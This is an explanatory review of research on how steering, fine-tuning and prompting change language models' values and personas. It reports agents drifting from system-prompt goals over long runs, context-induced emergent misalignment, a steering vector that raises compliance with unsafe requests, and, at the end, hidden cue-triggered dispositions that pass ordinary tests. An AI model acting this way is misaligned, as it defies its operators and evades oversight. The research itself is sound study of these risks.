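Combining weight updates with steering helped only slightly. The two tend to learn much the same change when trained together, so Adila and colleagues constrained their changes to perpendicular directions. This gave the best or joint-best result in five of nine comparisons, but always by less than one percentage point.

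### One family of updates

Several accounts from 2026 treat fine-tuning, LoRA and steering as versions of one operation. In *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a linear layer with input $h$ computes

$$h' = (W + m_1\Delta W)\,h + (b + m_2\Delta b)$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ set the strength of the change. Fine-tuning can change both $W$ and $b$. LoRA changes $W$ by a low-rank matrix, and steering changes only $b$. All three add a vector to the layer's output, namely $m_1\Delta W\,h + m_2\Delta b$. The part that comes from $\Delta W$ varies with the input, while $\Delta b$ is the same for every input.

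Xu and colleagues compared how the three kinds of update behave as their strength increases. For each question, they took an answer that expresses a trait and a matching answer that expresses its opposite, which the model gives with probabilities $P_+$ and $P_-$. They measured preference as $\log(P_+/P_-)$ and utility as the log-odds of $P_+ + P_-$, which reflects how likely the model is to give a sensible answer of either kind. Suppose an update lowers $P_+$ from 0.03 to 0.006 and $P_-$ from 0.01 to 0.001. Preference rises from about 1.1 to 1.8, but utility falls because the combined probability drops from 0.04 to 0.007.

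Xu and colleagues tested psychopathy, power-seeking and ten other concepts in Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B. As each of the three kinds of update grew stronger, preference rose roughly in proportion and then levelled off, while utility fell from its peak near zero strength. They suggest that strong updates push activations out of the region that the later layers learned to handle during training.

The similar curves help in choosing how strongly to steer, but they are weak evidence that the updates work the same way inside the network. Almost any smooth change looks linear when it is small, and almost any large disturbance damages a model's text. The experiments also applied each update to a single layer, while ordinary fine-tuning changes many layers.

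#### Converting one kind of update into another

Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, derive steering vectors directly from LoRA updates. Let $h(x,s)$ be the activation for prompt $x$ when the LoRA update has strength $s$. For small $s$,

$$h(x,s) \approx h(x,0) + s\,\frac{\partial h}{\partial s}(x,0)$$

The derivative is a vector we could add by steering, but it differs between prompts. Kunda and colleagues average it over many prompts to get one steering vector. The approximation is worse when the activation curves as $s$ increases, and when the derivative varies a lot between prompts.

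Suppose a LoRA update adds a fixed vector $2b$ to the activations on prompts about money and nothing on others. If half of the sample prompts are about money, the average is $b$. Steering with $b$ is then half as strong as it should be on prompts about money and has an unwanted effect on the rest. Averaging can therefore lose the part of a trained value that depends on context. In Kunda and colleagues' tests, these vectors still controlled behaviour more accurately than existing steering methods.

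Some LoRA updates add nearly the same direction everywhere. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma 3 12B to make consistently risky or consistently safe choices, without telling it which options were risky. The trained models could then report that they were risky or safe. Updating one layer was enough. The vectors this update added on training examples pointed along nearly the same line as those it added on an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar.

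For the safe model, the words most similar to this vector included "cautious" and "lowering". When Wang, Engels and colleagues trained a steering vector directly, without a LoRA update, it was at least as effective. So a lasting disposition trained into the weights can amount to little more than a steering vector. But the vector's effect can depend on the prompt. In a related experiment, a vector added to every prompt led the model to make risky choices only when a trigger phrase was present, apparently because the vector changed how later attention heads responded to that phrase.

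*Steer2Edit* (2026) instead goes from activations to weights. It pairs each steering vector with the weight matrices that write to the residual stream at the same place, and uses these pairings to edit individual parts of the network. Nadaf's failed attempts to remove a persona from the weights suggest that such edits may leave other routes to the same behaviour.

### Changes that a prompt cannot make

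Prompting and steering can produce similar updates, but they aren't interchangeable. A model accepts a finite number of prompts, and each produces one set of activations, whereas steering can move activations to points in between. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that, almost surely, no prompt produces exactly the same activations as steering. They conclude that changing a model by steering isn't evidence that a user could do the same with text. The proof rules out only exact matches, so a prompt might still produce similar activations or the same answer, although their searches in three models found no close matches.

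Fine-tuning can also make changes that no prompt can. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) gives an example with coins. Suppose a network has learned to predict flips of coins whose bias could be anything from always tails to always heads, and we now want it to predict coins that land heads either 20 or 80 per cent of the time. Example flips can narrow an ideal predictor's estimate to one bias or leave it spread over a wide range, but they can't restrict it to just those two biases. Replacing the flips with optimised vectors didn't overcome this limit. Training the weights can, because it changes how the network responds to each flip. Language models learn from far more varied data, and it is not known how often a limit of this kind matters for values.

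## How much context does it take to shift a model's values?

In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) proposed a formula that predicts how much text it takes to change a value, which we can't work out from the equivalence between prompts and weight patches. They treat a language model as if it held a belief about which persona it is speaking as. Examples of a persona's answers in the context count as evidence for that persona, and steering changes how likely the persona was before any examples.

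### Context as evidence

Let $c$ be a new persona, such as a narcissist, and let $c'$ be the alternative, the model's usual character. Bayes' rule makes the probability of each one, given the context $x$, proportional to its prior probability times the probability of $x$ if that character were speaking. Dividing one by the other and taking logarithms gives

$$\log\frac{p(c\mid x)}{p(c'\mid x)} = \log\frac{p(c)}{p(c')} + \log\frac{p(x\mid c)}{p(x\mid c')}$$

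The left side is the log-odds of the new persona relative to the usual character, which is zero when the two are equally likely. The first term on the right is the prior log-odds, before any examples. The second measures how much better the new persona explains the context than the usual character does.

If every example carried the same evidence, the second term would grow in proportion to the number of examples, $N$. Earlier research had found that each further example improves a model's predictions by less, so Bigelow and colleagues let the evidence grow as $\gamma N^{1-\alpha}$. Here $\gamma$ sets its strength and $\alpha$ sets how quickly the returns diminish. They also assume that the model represents the persona as a direction. Steering along it with strength $m$ then adds a fixed amount, $am$, to the log-odds, whatever the context contains. With $b$ for the prior log-odds, the formula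 they fit is

$$\log\frac{p(c\mid x)}{p(c'\mid x)} = am + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

and the sigmoid function turns the result into a probability.

Suppose the prior log-odds are −6 and the evidence equals the square root of the number of examples ($\gamma = 1$, $\alpha = 0.5$):

| Examples | Log-odds | Probability of the new persona | Probability with steering worth +2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.2% | 2% |
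| 4 | −4 | 2% | 12% |
| 16 | −2 | 12% | 50% |
| 25 | −1 | 27% | 73% |
| 36 | 0 | 50% | 88% |
| 49 | 1 | 73% | 95% |
| 100 | 4 | 98% | over 99% |

The first 16 examples raise the probability by 12 percentage points, while the 26th through 49th raise it by 46. The 36th example adds a twelfth as much evidence, measured in log-odds, as the first, but it raises the probability five times as much because the sigmoid is steepest near even odds. A tester who stopped at four examples could wrongly conclude that the context hardly matters.

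Setting the log-odds to zero gives the number of examples at the halfway point:

$$N^* = \left(-\frac{am+b}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

In this case it takes $6^2 = 36$ examples without steering and $4^2 = 16$ with steering worth +2. The effect of steering also depends on the context. Steering adds less than 2 points to the probability when there are no examples and 38 points when there are 36, so a steering vector that seems to do nothing on a short prompt may have a large effect on a long one.

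### Testing the formula

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on questionnaires for five personas: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. The model answered yes or no to whether it would say a given statement. "Yes" matched the persona for half the statements and "no" for the rest, so a model could not match it by agreeing with everything. The context held up to 128 earlier questions, answered as the persona would. They combined 25 example counts with 29 steering strengths, averaged the model's answers over 100 random contexts for each pair, and fitted $a$, $b$, $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ to the averages.

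The formula's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit had an average correlation with the model's behaviour of 0.98 in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and 0.97 in Gemma 2 9B. The formula also predicted the halfway points, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. It fitted Llama-3.1-70B equally well, but that model switched persona after only a few examples. The results may explain why many-shot prompting, which fills a prompt with examples, can have little effect over many examples and then change a model's behaviour abruptly.

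These predictions were easier than the correlations suggest. The researchers left out two or three neighbouring steering strengths at a time, so the formula usually had data from both sides of the gap. They never left out all the data for a given number of examples, so the results don't show that a developer could test a model with ten examples and predict its behaviour with a hundred. The formula also fails under very strong steering, which pushed the answers towards chance even in long contexts.

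The examples and the test questions came from the same questionnaires, so the results don't show whether a persona picked up from context affects answers on other subjects. In *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues tested this by giving Llama 3.3 70B harmless biographical facts about Adolf Hitler. The model identified as Hitler about half the time after six facts and almost always after fifteen, and the same formula fitted this increase well. Its average alignment score fell from about 92 to 53 out of 100 on five unrelated questions, and from about 91 to 74 on a broader set of 38.

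Three other datasets, on German cities, Israeli dishes and bird names, caused essentially no change of persona with up to 90 examples in context, although fine-tuning on them had changed a model's persona. Berczi and colleagues suggest that the examples have to point to a coherent character that the model already knows from pretraining. If no such character is much more likely than the usual assistant to write a given list of bird names, more names add little evidence for a different persona.

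If training sets the prior, a persona trained for longer should need more evidence to undo. Berczi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the same kind of facts, then filled the prompt with an ordinary assistant's answers. These answers restored 68 per cent of the lost alignment when the model had been fine-tuned for two passes through the data, but only 14 per cent after five passes. In the versions with one or two passes, however, the first four to eight answers made the model identify as Hitler more often, perhaps because their question-and-answer format resembled the training data. The formula can't produce that rise if every ordinary answer counts as evidence for the assistant persona.

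### Misalignment from examples in a prompt

Examples of bad advice in a prompt can also make a model misaligned on unrelated subjects. An early attempt to produce emergent misalignment this way failed, but Afonin and colleagues reported in 2025 that a few narrow examples were enough, with no change to the weights. They explained the effect as a conflict between safety and following the context, and found that telling the model to prioritize the context made the effect stronger.

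In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether bad advice in the context is enough by itself to make a model's answers misaligned. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the same eight pieces of reckless advice either as an assistant's replies to users or as excerpts from documents to consult, then asked it 64 other questions. They repeated this with ten different sets of advice on finance and ten on extreme sports. Misaligned answers were 30 percentage points more common after the replies than after the documents for finance, and 32 points more common for sports. Under 1 per cent of answers were misaligned after the documents. The gap was nearly as large on 35 questions unrelated to money, danger, medicine or crime.

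Bayes' rule may explain why the form matters, as with insecure code written for a security course. Reckless replies from an assistant are much more likely if the assistant is reckless, but a document containing reckless advice is about equally likely whatever the assistant is like, so the ratio $p(x\mid c)/p(x\mid c')$ is close to 1 and its logarithm is close to zero.

However, Liu, Wang and colleagues point out that ordinary instruction following could also produce their results. A model that continues any pattern it is given will continue a harmful one, even if it has no belief about its own character. When they asked Gemini to continue a pattern of safe advice, it gave no misaligned answers. Misaligned answers also fell from 40–56 per cent to zero when a system message labelled the supplied text as untrusted evidence, so a short instruction can outweigh several examples.

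Two further results limit how widely the belief-dynamics formula applies. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed no gap between the two forms. The formula might explain this by a very low prior for the reckless persona, but training that teaches a model to refuse might also be the cause. In Gemini, the effect of financial advice was strongest with two to eight examples and weakened with more, because the model refused more often. In the formula, by contrast, more examples of a persona can only make that persona more likely.

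### Debate, persuasion and reading

Most conversations contain arguments and information rather than repeated examples of one persona. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models for their position on a question, gave them an activity that filled the context, and asked again. In one activity, two models debated moral dilemmas and safety questions over several rounds. In another, a model read up to 80,000 words of political writing and answered survey questions on subjects such as gun control. The researchers also tested behaviour, by asking which action a model would take or letting it choose between tools that implied different positions. The table gives the percentage of positions that changed:

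| Model | Stated, after debate | Behaviour, after debate | Stated, after reading | Behaviour, after reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 40.6 | 13.5 | 10.1 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9 | 40.0 | 18.4 | 17.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 23.9 | 12.2 | 9.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 17.8 | 6.7 | 15.6 |

GPT-5 changed 72.7 per cent of its stated positions in ten rounds when another model tried to persuade it with relevant facts. Stated positions mostly changed in the early rounds, while behaviour kept changing as the conversation grew longer. Reading also moved models' stated positions towards the politics of the text. This shift generally grew as the models read more of the conservative texts, but with progressive texts it appeared early or not at all, perhaps because the models' initial answers already leaned progressive.

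The high rates after debate partly reflect the choice of questions. Geng and colleagues chose moral and safety questions on which models often disagree, and a model may be close to undecided on many of them. In the belief-dynamics formula, evidence has its largest effect near even odds, so firmly held positions could be much harder to change. A good argument may also change a model's answer by changing its view of the facts while leaving its values the same.

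Geng and colleagues tried to find out which part of a text changed the model's answers by hiding the 10 to 200 sentences most relevant to each survey question. In this smaller test, Grok 4 changed 90 per cent of its answers after reading the full conservative texts, and 83 to 90 per cent with those sentences hidden. They conclude that a text's overall framing matters more than specific information. But the relevant sentences alone changed 77 to 90 per cent of the answers, so either part of these texts had nearly as much effect as the whole.

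### Long agent runs

An agent's context fills up with files and records of its own actions as it works through a task. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave three coding agents twelve tasks in a row under a system prompt rule that favoured one value over another, such as efficiency over security. In some runs, comments in the code argued for the opposite value. When the comments argued for security, GPT-5 mini broke the efficiency rule more and more often, and by the ninth task it did so in all ten runs. It seldom drifted from security towards efficiency.

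GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 also drifted towards privacy when a rule told them to keep user records identifiable, but they did not drift away from it. We would expect this if training had given these models a prior that favours security and privacy, because arguments for those values would then need to add less evidence. Grok Code Fast 1 drifted away from privacy. The comments accumulated along with the rest of the context, so the growing violation rates may reflect repeated arguments more than the length of the run.

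An agent's record of past actions can influence it more than direct pressure. In Menon, Saebo and colleagues' *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), agents managed a simulated investment fund with instructions to maximise profit, while messages from stakeholders urged them to protect the environment. Every model except the older GPT-4o-mini kept to its goal almost perfectly for 30 steps. The researchers then had other models take over from GPT-4o-mini after it drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued its drift, and only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the original goal.

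Some of this drift may not be a change of goal. In a related test, several models put new money into profitable shares but failed to sell the environmental ones they had inherited. GPT-5-mini also struggled to return to the goal until the system prompt stated explicitly that the whole budget, including shares already held, had to serve it. In a simulated emergency room, where agents decided the order of patients in a queue, most models recovered from an inherited record of drift. Menon and colleagues suggest that recovery was easier there because the agents had a simpler choice of actions.

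If drift built up steadily, the longest sessions would show the most. Ding, Yu and colleagues (*ContextEcho*, 2026) looked for this trend in 57 real sessions, mostly in software development. They copied the context at several points, asked the copy unrelated questions, such as its favourite programming language, and compared the answers with those given after meaningless filler of the same length. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 3 on how closely it kept to the usual assistant's manner. In one session with 1,242 user turns, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower after the real context than after the filler.

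Across the 57 sessions, the drift was present a tenth of the way through and declined slightly afterwards. Shuffled sessions and unrelated ones had a similar effect, so the cause seems to be coding work in general rather than the events of a particular session. Summarising the context to save space, which coding tools do automatically, did not reliably remove the drift. The average size of the effect is uncertain, because different judge models gave conflicting results even for its direction. The tests also measured how the model answered more than the values it expressed, and unlike research on drift along the Assistant Axis, they did not measure activations.

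*Drift No More?* (2025) also found that drift levels off in long conversations, and that reminders of the goal reduce it. It explains the plateau as a balance between new disturbances and the fading influence of old ones. In a simple version, if each turn kept 80 per cent of the existing drift and added 0.1, drift would settle at 0.5 however long the conversation lasted. In the belief-dynamics formula, old evidence doesn't fade, so evidence keeps accumulating. The formula may therefore suit a prompt full of consistent examples better than a real session, where the first few exchanges may establish what kind of conversation it is and the rest add little.

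### Does the network compute a belief?

The formula could predict behaviour well even if nothing in the network corresponds to a belief. With two possible answers, a language model's probability of "yes" is already the sigmoid of the difference between its scores for "yes" and "no". If examples and steering each shift that difference smoothly in one direction, their effects will add in log-odds and produce the same curves. Calling the steering term a prior is also partly a choice of words, since a fixed amount added to the log-odds could equally represent one extra piece of evidence.

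The fitted curves describe averages over 100 contexts. The average would still rise smoothly if the model switched persona abruptly, but after a different number of examples in each context. Bigelow and colleagues acknowledge that their formula fits averages better than individual results, and that they tested only one way of computing steering vectors.

They also considered only two hypotheses at a time, the persona and its absence. Real contexts often fit several characters. For example, bad advice could come from someone malicious, ignorant or joking. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on such advice activated features for sarcasm as well as for a toxic persona. Evidence against the usual assistant would then have to be divided among the alternatives, and that division can't be represented by a single number.

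There is also direct evidence against a strictly Bayesian reading. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested a property that Bayesian predictions must have when the order of the data doesn't matter. Suppose a predictor gives a coin a 60 per cent chance of heads and would raise this to 65 per cent after seeing heads. It must then lower it to 52.5 per cent after seeing tails, so that the average of its possible next predictions, weighted by their probability, stays at 60: $0.6 \times 65 + 0.4 \times 52.5 = 60$. The language models violated this property, and their uncertainty did not shrink with more data as it should have. They concluded that learning from context is not Bayesian. The diminishing returns in Bigelow and colleagues' formula also conflict with the simplest Bayesian account, in which independent examples of equal quality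 count equally.

A model can depart from exact Bayesian updating and still keep a rough running estimate of who is speaking. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) looks for this estimate in the activations rather than inferring it from yes-or-no answers. It describes an activation as a mixture of vectors, one for each persona, and tracks how the proportions change as the context accumulates statements from one persona. This method can handle more than two personas, but, like a probe, it doesn't show whether the model uses the mixture to choose its answers.

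## Do trained and prompted values use the same machinery?

Training and a system prompt can each lead a model to give the same cautious advice, but the network may produce it differently in each case. If so, the persona vectors and value neurons that researchers found by telling a model to adopt a trait may describe role-play better than they describe the model's ordinary behaviour.

Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*. Working mainly with Qwen2.5-7B, they found that trained and prompted values rely partly on the same directions and neurons, and that prompting adds something of its own.

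### A pair of directions for each value

Han and colleagues collected 26,334 questions that real users had asked chatbots and that were relevant to Schwartz's ten values. For each value, the model answered with an empty system prompt and again with one that named the value. In one prompt, they told the model that it valued stimulation, which they defined as excitement, novelty and challenge. They used 500 versions of the prompt for each value so that the results would not depend on one wording.

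GPT-4o-mini then classified each answer by whether it expressed the value. For answers generated without a system prompt, the difference in means between those that expressed the value and those that did not gave a trained direction, $t$. The same calculation for answers generated with a system prompt gave a prompted direction, $p$.

To find out what $t$ contains that $p$ does not, they removed the part of $t$ that lies along $p$:

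$$t_\perp = t - \frac{t\cdot p}{p\cdot p}\,p$$

Suppose $t$ is $(3,1)$ and $p$ is $(3,-1)$. Then $t\cdot p$ is 8 and $p\cdot p$ is 10, so the part of $t$ that lies along $p$ is $0.8 \times (3,-1) = (2.4,-0.8)$. Removing it leaves a trained remainder of $(0.6,1.8)$, which is at right angles to $p$. Removing the part of $p$ that lies along $t$ leaves a prompted remainder of $(0.6,-1.8)$.

Han and colleagues also used a singular value decomposition to find the axis that the two directions have most in common. In the example, this axis is $(1,0)$, because both vectors extend 3 units along it. The trained direction's unique part lies along $(0,1)$, and the prompted direction's lies along $(0,-1)$. Each remainder differs slightly from the corresponding unique part because it still extends 0.6 units along the shared axis.

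### Steering with each direction

The researchers steered Qwen2.5-7B with these vectors and gave it the Portrait Values Questionnaire in five languages, although the vectors came from English answers. In a second version, the model answered in its own words and GPT-4o scored the answers from 0 to 10. The table shows the average change in score across the ten values and five languages:

| Vector added | Six-point questionnaire | Free answers |
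|---|---|---|
| Trained direction | +1.74 | +0.98 |
| Prompted direction | +2.21 | +1.04 |
| Trained remainder | +0.47 | +0.48 |
| Prompted remainder | +1.62 | +0.52 |

Both full directions made the model express the values more strongly. They also affected its decisions in MACHIAVELLI, a set of text-based games that measures harmful and power-seeking choices. Steering towards power raised the power-seeking score by 11.3 per cent with the prompted direction and 6.6 per cent with the trained one. Steering towards benevolence lowered the score by about 3 per cent with either direction.

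On the questionnaire, the prompted remainder kept nearly three-quarters of the full direction's effect, while the trained remainder kept about a quarter. Han and colleagues infer that the prompted direction contains extra information that helps it steer the model. But when Qwen2.5-7B answered in its own words, each remainder kept about half the effect. The difference was clearer in Llama-3.1-8B, where the trained remainder raised free-answer scores by only 0.03 on average and the prompted remainder by 0.35.

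Vector length may explain part of the difference. Removing the overlap shortens both vectors to the same fraction of their original length, 60 per cent in the example. The steering formula adds each vector at its own length, so if the prompted vector were longer to begin with, its remainder would also be longer and would have a stronger steering effect.

Stronger steering can also reduce the effect. When the researchers doubled the steering strength in Llama-3.1-8B, the average effect of the full prompted direction on the questionnaire fell from +1.40 to +0.27, while the effect of its remainder rose from +1.05 to +1.41. A comparison at a single strength therefore can't measure how much of a value's machinery each remainder contains.

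### Schwartz's circle in the shared part

We can use Schwartz's theory to test whether the axes shared by trained and prompted values have anything to do with values. If these axes follow Schwartz's circle, benevolence should be near universalism and far from achievement.

Han and colleagues reduced the ten shared axes to two dimensions, which kept 72.5 per cent of their variation, and found that related values clustered together. They then rotated and scaled the points to match Schwartz's circle as closely as possible and measured the fit, where 1 is perfect. In Qwen2.5-7B, the fit for the four broad groups of values was 0.71, compared with 0.56 for random directions. For the ten separate values it was 0.29, compared with 0.23. In Llama-3.1-8B, the fit for the ten values was 0.25, the same as for random directions. The evidence is therefore better for the broad layout than for the exact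 order.

The differences between the trained and prompted directions showed no such circle. *Steering Geometry* (2026) gives some independent support for the circle, using a finer list of twenty values. In its plots of steering vectors, values from the same quarter of the circle cluster together, and conservation lies apart from openness to change.

The circle suggests that the shared part represents what the values mean, but a model could learn the circle from human writing without holding any of the values. Steering is the evidence that these representations can influence answers.

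### Why the overlap may be too large

Some of the overlap probably comes from how Han and colleagues built the directions. In one of their examples for achievement, the answer that expresses the value advises a user who wants a higher salary, while the answer that doesn't express it advises a user who wants to stop measuring their self-worth by productivity. A direction that separates these answers will partly represent the subject of the question. Since the same questions appear with and without a system prompt, their subjects can make $t$ and $p$ more alike even if the two kinds of value expression work differently. Comparing different answers to the same question would reduce this problem.

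The labels could have a similar effect. If GPT-4o-mini tends to label an answer as achievement whenever it mentions success, both directions will contain a component for talk of success. Its labels matched those of human annotators on 91.5 per cent of the 300 items checked, which makes widespread mislabelling unlikely. But the annotators could have relied on the same words, so their agreement doesn't show that the answers share a deeper motive.

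Both directions also come from the same instruction-tuned model. Han and colleagues suggest that the shared part is a core representation of values that forms mainly in pretraining, is refined in post-training, and underlies both kinds of expression. This is plausible because Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that persona vectors from early in pretraining could still steer a finished assistant. They also found that different ways of bringing out a persona emphasise different facets of it, so we shouldn't expect $t$ and $p$ to match exactly even if they represent the same value.

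In this experiment, a "trained" value means any value the model expresses without a system prompt, including values that the user's question invites. The experiment did not train a new value into a model and compare the result with prompting. The overlap is therefore evidence that one model reuses some machinery with and without a system prompt. It is weaker evidence that fine-tuning a model on a value would change the same machinery that a prompt activates.

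### Situations and names

To connect the directions with the weights, Han and colleagues looked for neurons whose write vectors had a large component in the plane of $t$ and $p$. They classed a neuron as shared, trained-only or prompted-only if that component lay within 30 degrees of the matching axis. Neurons with random directions in the plane would fall into the three groups equally often, but in Qwen2.5-7B shared neurons were the most common at every threshold they tried. Amplifying the shared neurons raised questionnaire scores by 1.44 on average, compared with 0.39 for trained-only and 0.86 for prompted-only neurons.

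They then collected the web text that activated each neuron most strongly and had a language model describe what the passages had in common. Some trained-only neurons responded to situations where a value matters. One achievement neuron, for example, responded to accounts of personal projects and overcoming setbacks, even when the text did not mention achievement. Prompted-only neurons responded more to a value's name and closely associated words, such as "warning" and "threat" for security.

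This contrast is based on only the 5 to 9 per cent of selected neurons, depending on the threshold, whose descriptions had a recognisable link to values. One of the leading trained-only neurons for tradition responded to the word "standard", and many of the descriptions for Llama-3.1-8B mention only common words such as "the" and "of".

The models' wording gives broader evidence of a difference. Steering Qwen2.5-7B towards achievement with the trained direction often produced words such as "work" and "project", while the prompted direction produced "achievement", "growth" and "goals". When the researchers did no steering, the model's answers were also less varied with a value prompt than without one.

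A prompt might narrow the vocabulary because the model repeats the prompt's words. To test this, Han and colleagues wrote prompts that described behaviour, such as seeking out difficult tasks and setting demanding goals, without naming the value. They scored how widely each direction spread its support over the vocabulary, where higher scores mean a wider spread. The score was 0.141 for the original prompts, 0.159 for the new ones and 0.313 for the trained direction. Repetition therefore seems to explain only a small part of the difference.

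### What prompting adds to every value

For each value, Han and colleagues also subtracted the trained direction from the prompted one. The ten difference vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.476 with each other, far above chance. If each difference were the sum of a shared vector and an unrelated vector specific to that value, the shared vector would account for nearly half of the difference's squared length. The prompted directions for tradition and hedonism therefore differ from the trained ones in partly the same way, even though the two values conflict.

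Han and colleagues interpret this common component as general compliance with instructions. Their method gives a reason to expect such a component. When the system prompt contains an instruction to express a value, the model complies only if its answer expresses that value. The prompted direction will therefore tend to include the difference between compliance and non-compliance, whichever value is prompted. There is no such instruction when the system prompt is empty.

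Adding the average difference vector also made models more likely to comply with unsafe requests, including a base model without instruction tuning. Its effect on harmless instructions was mixed. When the instruction was to translate a sentence and give a person in it a particular gender, strong steering raised accuracy from 40 to 45 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B and from 46 to 52 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B. On a test of simple constraints, such as including a keyword or using a set format, accuracy rose from 28.5 to 30.4 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B but fell from 30.3 to 14.6 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B.

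The researchers suggest that the component can change how a model uses its existing abilities but can't add new ones. That doesn't explain why Llama-3.1-8B lost half its accuracy on the second test. The steering may have been strong enough to damage the model's answers, or "compliance" may be too broad a name for the component.

Another possibility is that the component partly represents speaking in character. Several of the prompts asked the model to role-play or gave it a personal profile. *Many Are My Names* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to compare Gemma-3-4B's default assistant with characters that the model played or wrote about in stories. Over successive layers, the characters diverged from the assistant, gaining features specific to each character and sharing what the study calls an immersive state. A value prompt that assigns a role could activate the same state, whatever value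 it names.

Prompts may also change a trait without using the direction that steering uses. In *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial* (2026), steering Llama and Mistral models raised both their empathy scores and their activations along the empathy direction. Persona prompts could change the scores greatly while moving the activations much less along that direction. This agrees with Han and colleagues' finding that prompted expression has its own components, though empathy is only one trait.

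### Comparing prompting, steering and fine-tuning

If prompting and steering worked the same way, they should succeed and fail on the same targets. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) tested this on 50 behaviours in Llama-3.1-8B, with another model scoring each answer from 0 to 100. Steering scored 90.8 and prompting 87.9 for personality traits, and 71.3 and 69.4 for undesirable behaviours such as deception and power-seeking. But steering did much worse than prompting for stock characters such as pirates (67.1 versus 88.7) and public figures such as Marie Curie (51.4 versus 89.1).

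Bas and Novak conclude that steering can shift a disposition but can't supply the knowledge needed to play a particular person. If so, a broad value should be easier to steer than a character who holds it. The steered answers were also much less coherent, with an average score of 49.3 compared with about 88 for prompting. The study describes fine-tuning as a third method but reports no scores for it.

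*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) found a similar pattern when it varied how specific the target was. Steering could match or beat prompting on the broadest targets, but its performance varied much more with the level of detail. Prompting worked about equally well at every level.

The difference between steering and prompting depends partly on how researchers steer. Unlike ordinary steering, a prompt acts more strongly at some tokens than at others. When Heyman and Vandeputte prompted Llama-3.2-3B to be sycophantic, the effect was strongest at sentence boundaries and at points where the answer could become more or less flattering.

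The study compared methods at the level of coherence that prompting achieved, averaging scores for evil, sycophancy and hallucination in each of three models. Across the models, ordinary steering with a difference in means at one layer scored between 29 and 35 out of 100, while prompting scored between 72 and 96. The study's own method, which imitates a prompt's changing effect at every layer, scored between 84 and 96.

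Steering with a constant vector at every layer worked about as well as varying the strength by token when the vector was trained to imitate the same prompts. The later layers seem to redistribute the constant vector's effect so that it resembles the effect of a prompt. Varying the strength by token therefore makes steering more like prompting inside the network, but it isn't always necessary for getting similar answers.

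Prompted expression also varies with the prompt's wording. In the middle and later layers of Llama-3.2-3B, two prompts that asked for sycophancy in different words had less similar effects on the activations than a prompt and its trained imitation. A direction derived from one prompt may miss some of another prompt's effects, which supports Han and colleagues' decision to use many versions of a prompt.

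Heyman and Vandeputte also compared their method with published results for fine-tuning on 500 concepts in Gemma-2-2B. On a scale from 0 to 2, supervised fine-tuning scored 0.71, LoRA 0.64, prompting 0.73 and their method 0.87. Each concept had only 72 training examples, and most of the concepts were not values, so these scores are weak evidence about a value that a developer instils with a large dataset.

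Fine-tuned behaviour can look more natural than prompted behaviour. In *Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning* (2026), a Qwen2.5 model prompted to act paranoid kept adding reminders that it was an AI and advice to seek help. After fine-tuning, it interpreted ambiguous events as threats by default and left out the disclaimers. The study concludes that training fundamentally changed the model's response tendencies. However, the disclaimers could have disappeared just because the training examples didn't contain any.

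*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) measured whether models internally represent statements as true. Llama 3.3 70B, fine-tuned to play characters, adopted their identities 98 per cent of the time. But for falsehoods that people of the character's era believed, the measure moved only 0.05 towards its value for true statements, and the model defended these falsehoods only 14 per cent of the time when challenged. In models with emergent misalignment, the measure moved 0.28 for a different set of falsehoods, associated with historical evil, and the models defended them 56 per cent of the time. These tests concern beliefs rather than values, but they show that fine-tuning can produce something close to role-play in one case and a deeper internal change in another.

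## Can a value sit in the weights and show only in some contexts?

A model can pass every ordinary test of its values and still behave badly when a prompt contains a particular cue. Training adjusts a model's answers only in the contexts the training data covers. If every example of bad behaviour shares some feature, such as a topic or an answer format, the model can learn to behave badly only when that feature is present.

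A single neuron could store such a disposition. It would work like the neuron in the insulting poem example, but push towards harmful advice when the cue is present. A researcher who uses only prompts without the cue will see normal answers, find none of the neuron's output in the residual stream, and see no change after removing the neuron. Safety training on the same prompts can't correct the neuron either, because the gradient for an inactive ReLU neuron is zero.

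Real models store conditions less neatly, but Zhao and colleagues found evidence of where a condition takes effect. They took the models they had fine-tuned under different system prompts and replaced the activations at one layer with those from before fine-tuning. Habits that appeared mainly under the training prompt depended more on activations at the system prompt, while habits that had spread to other prompts depended more on activations at the tokens that open the assistant's reply, which are the same in every conversation.

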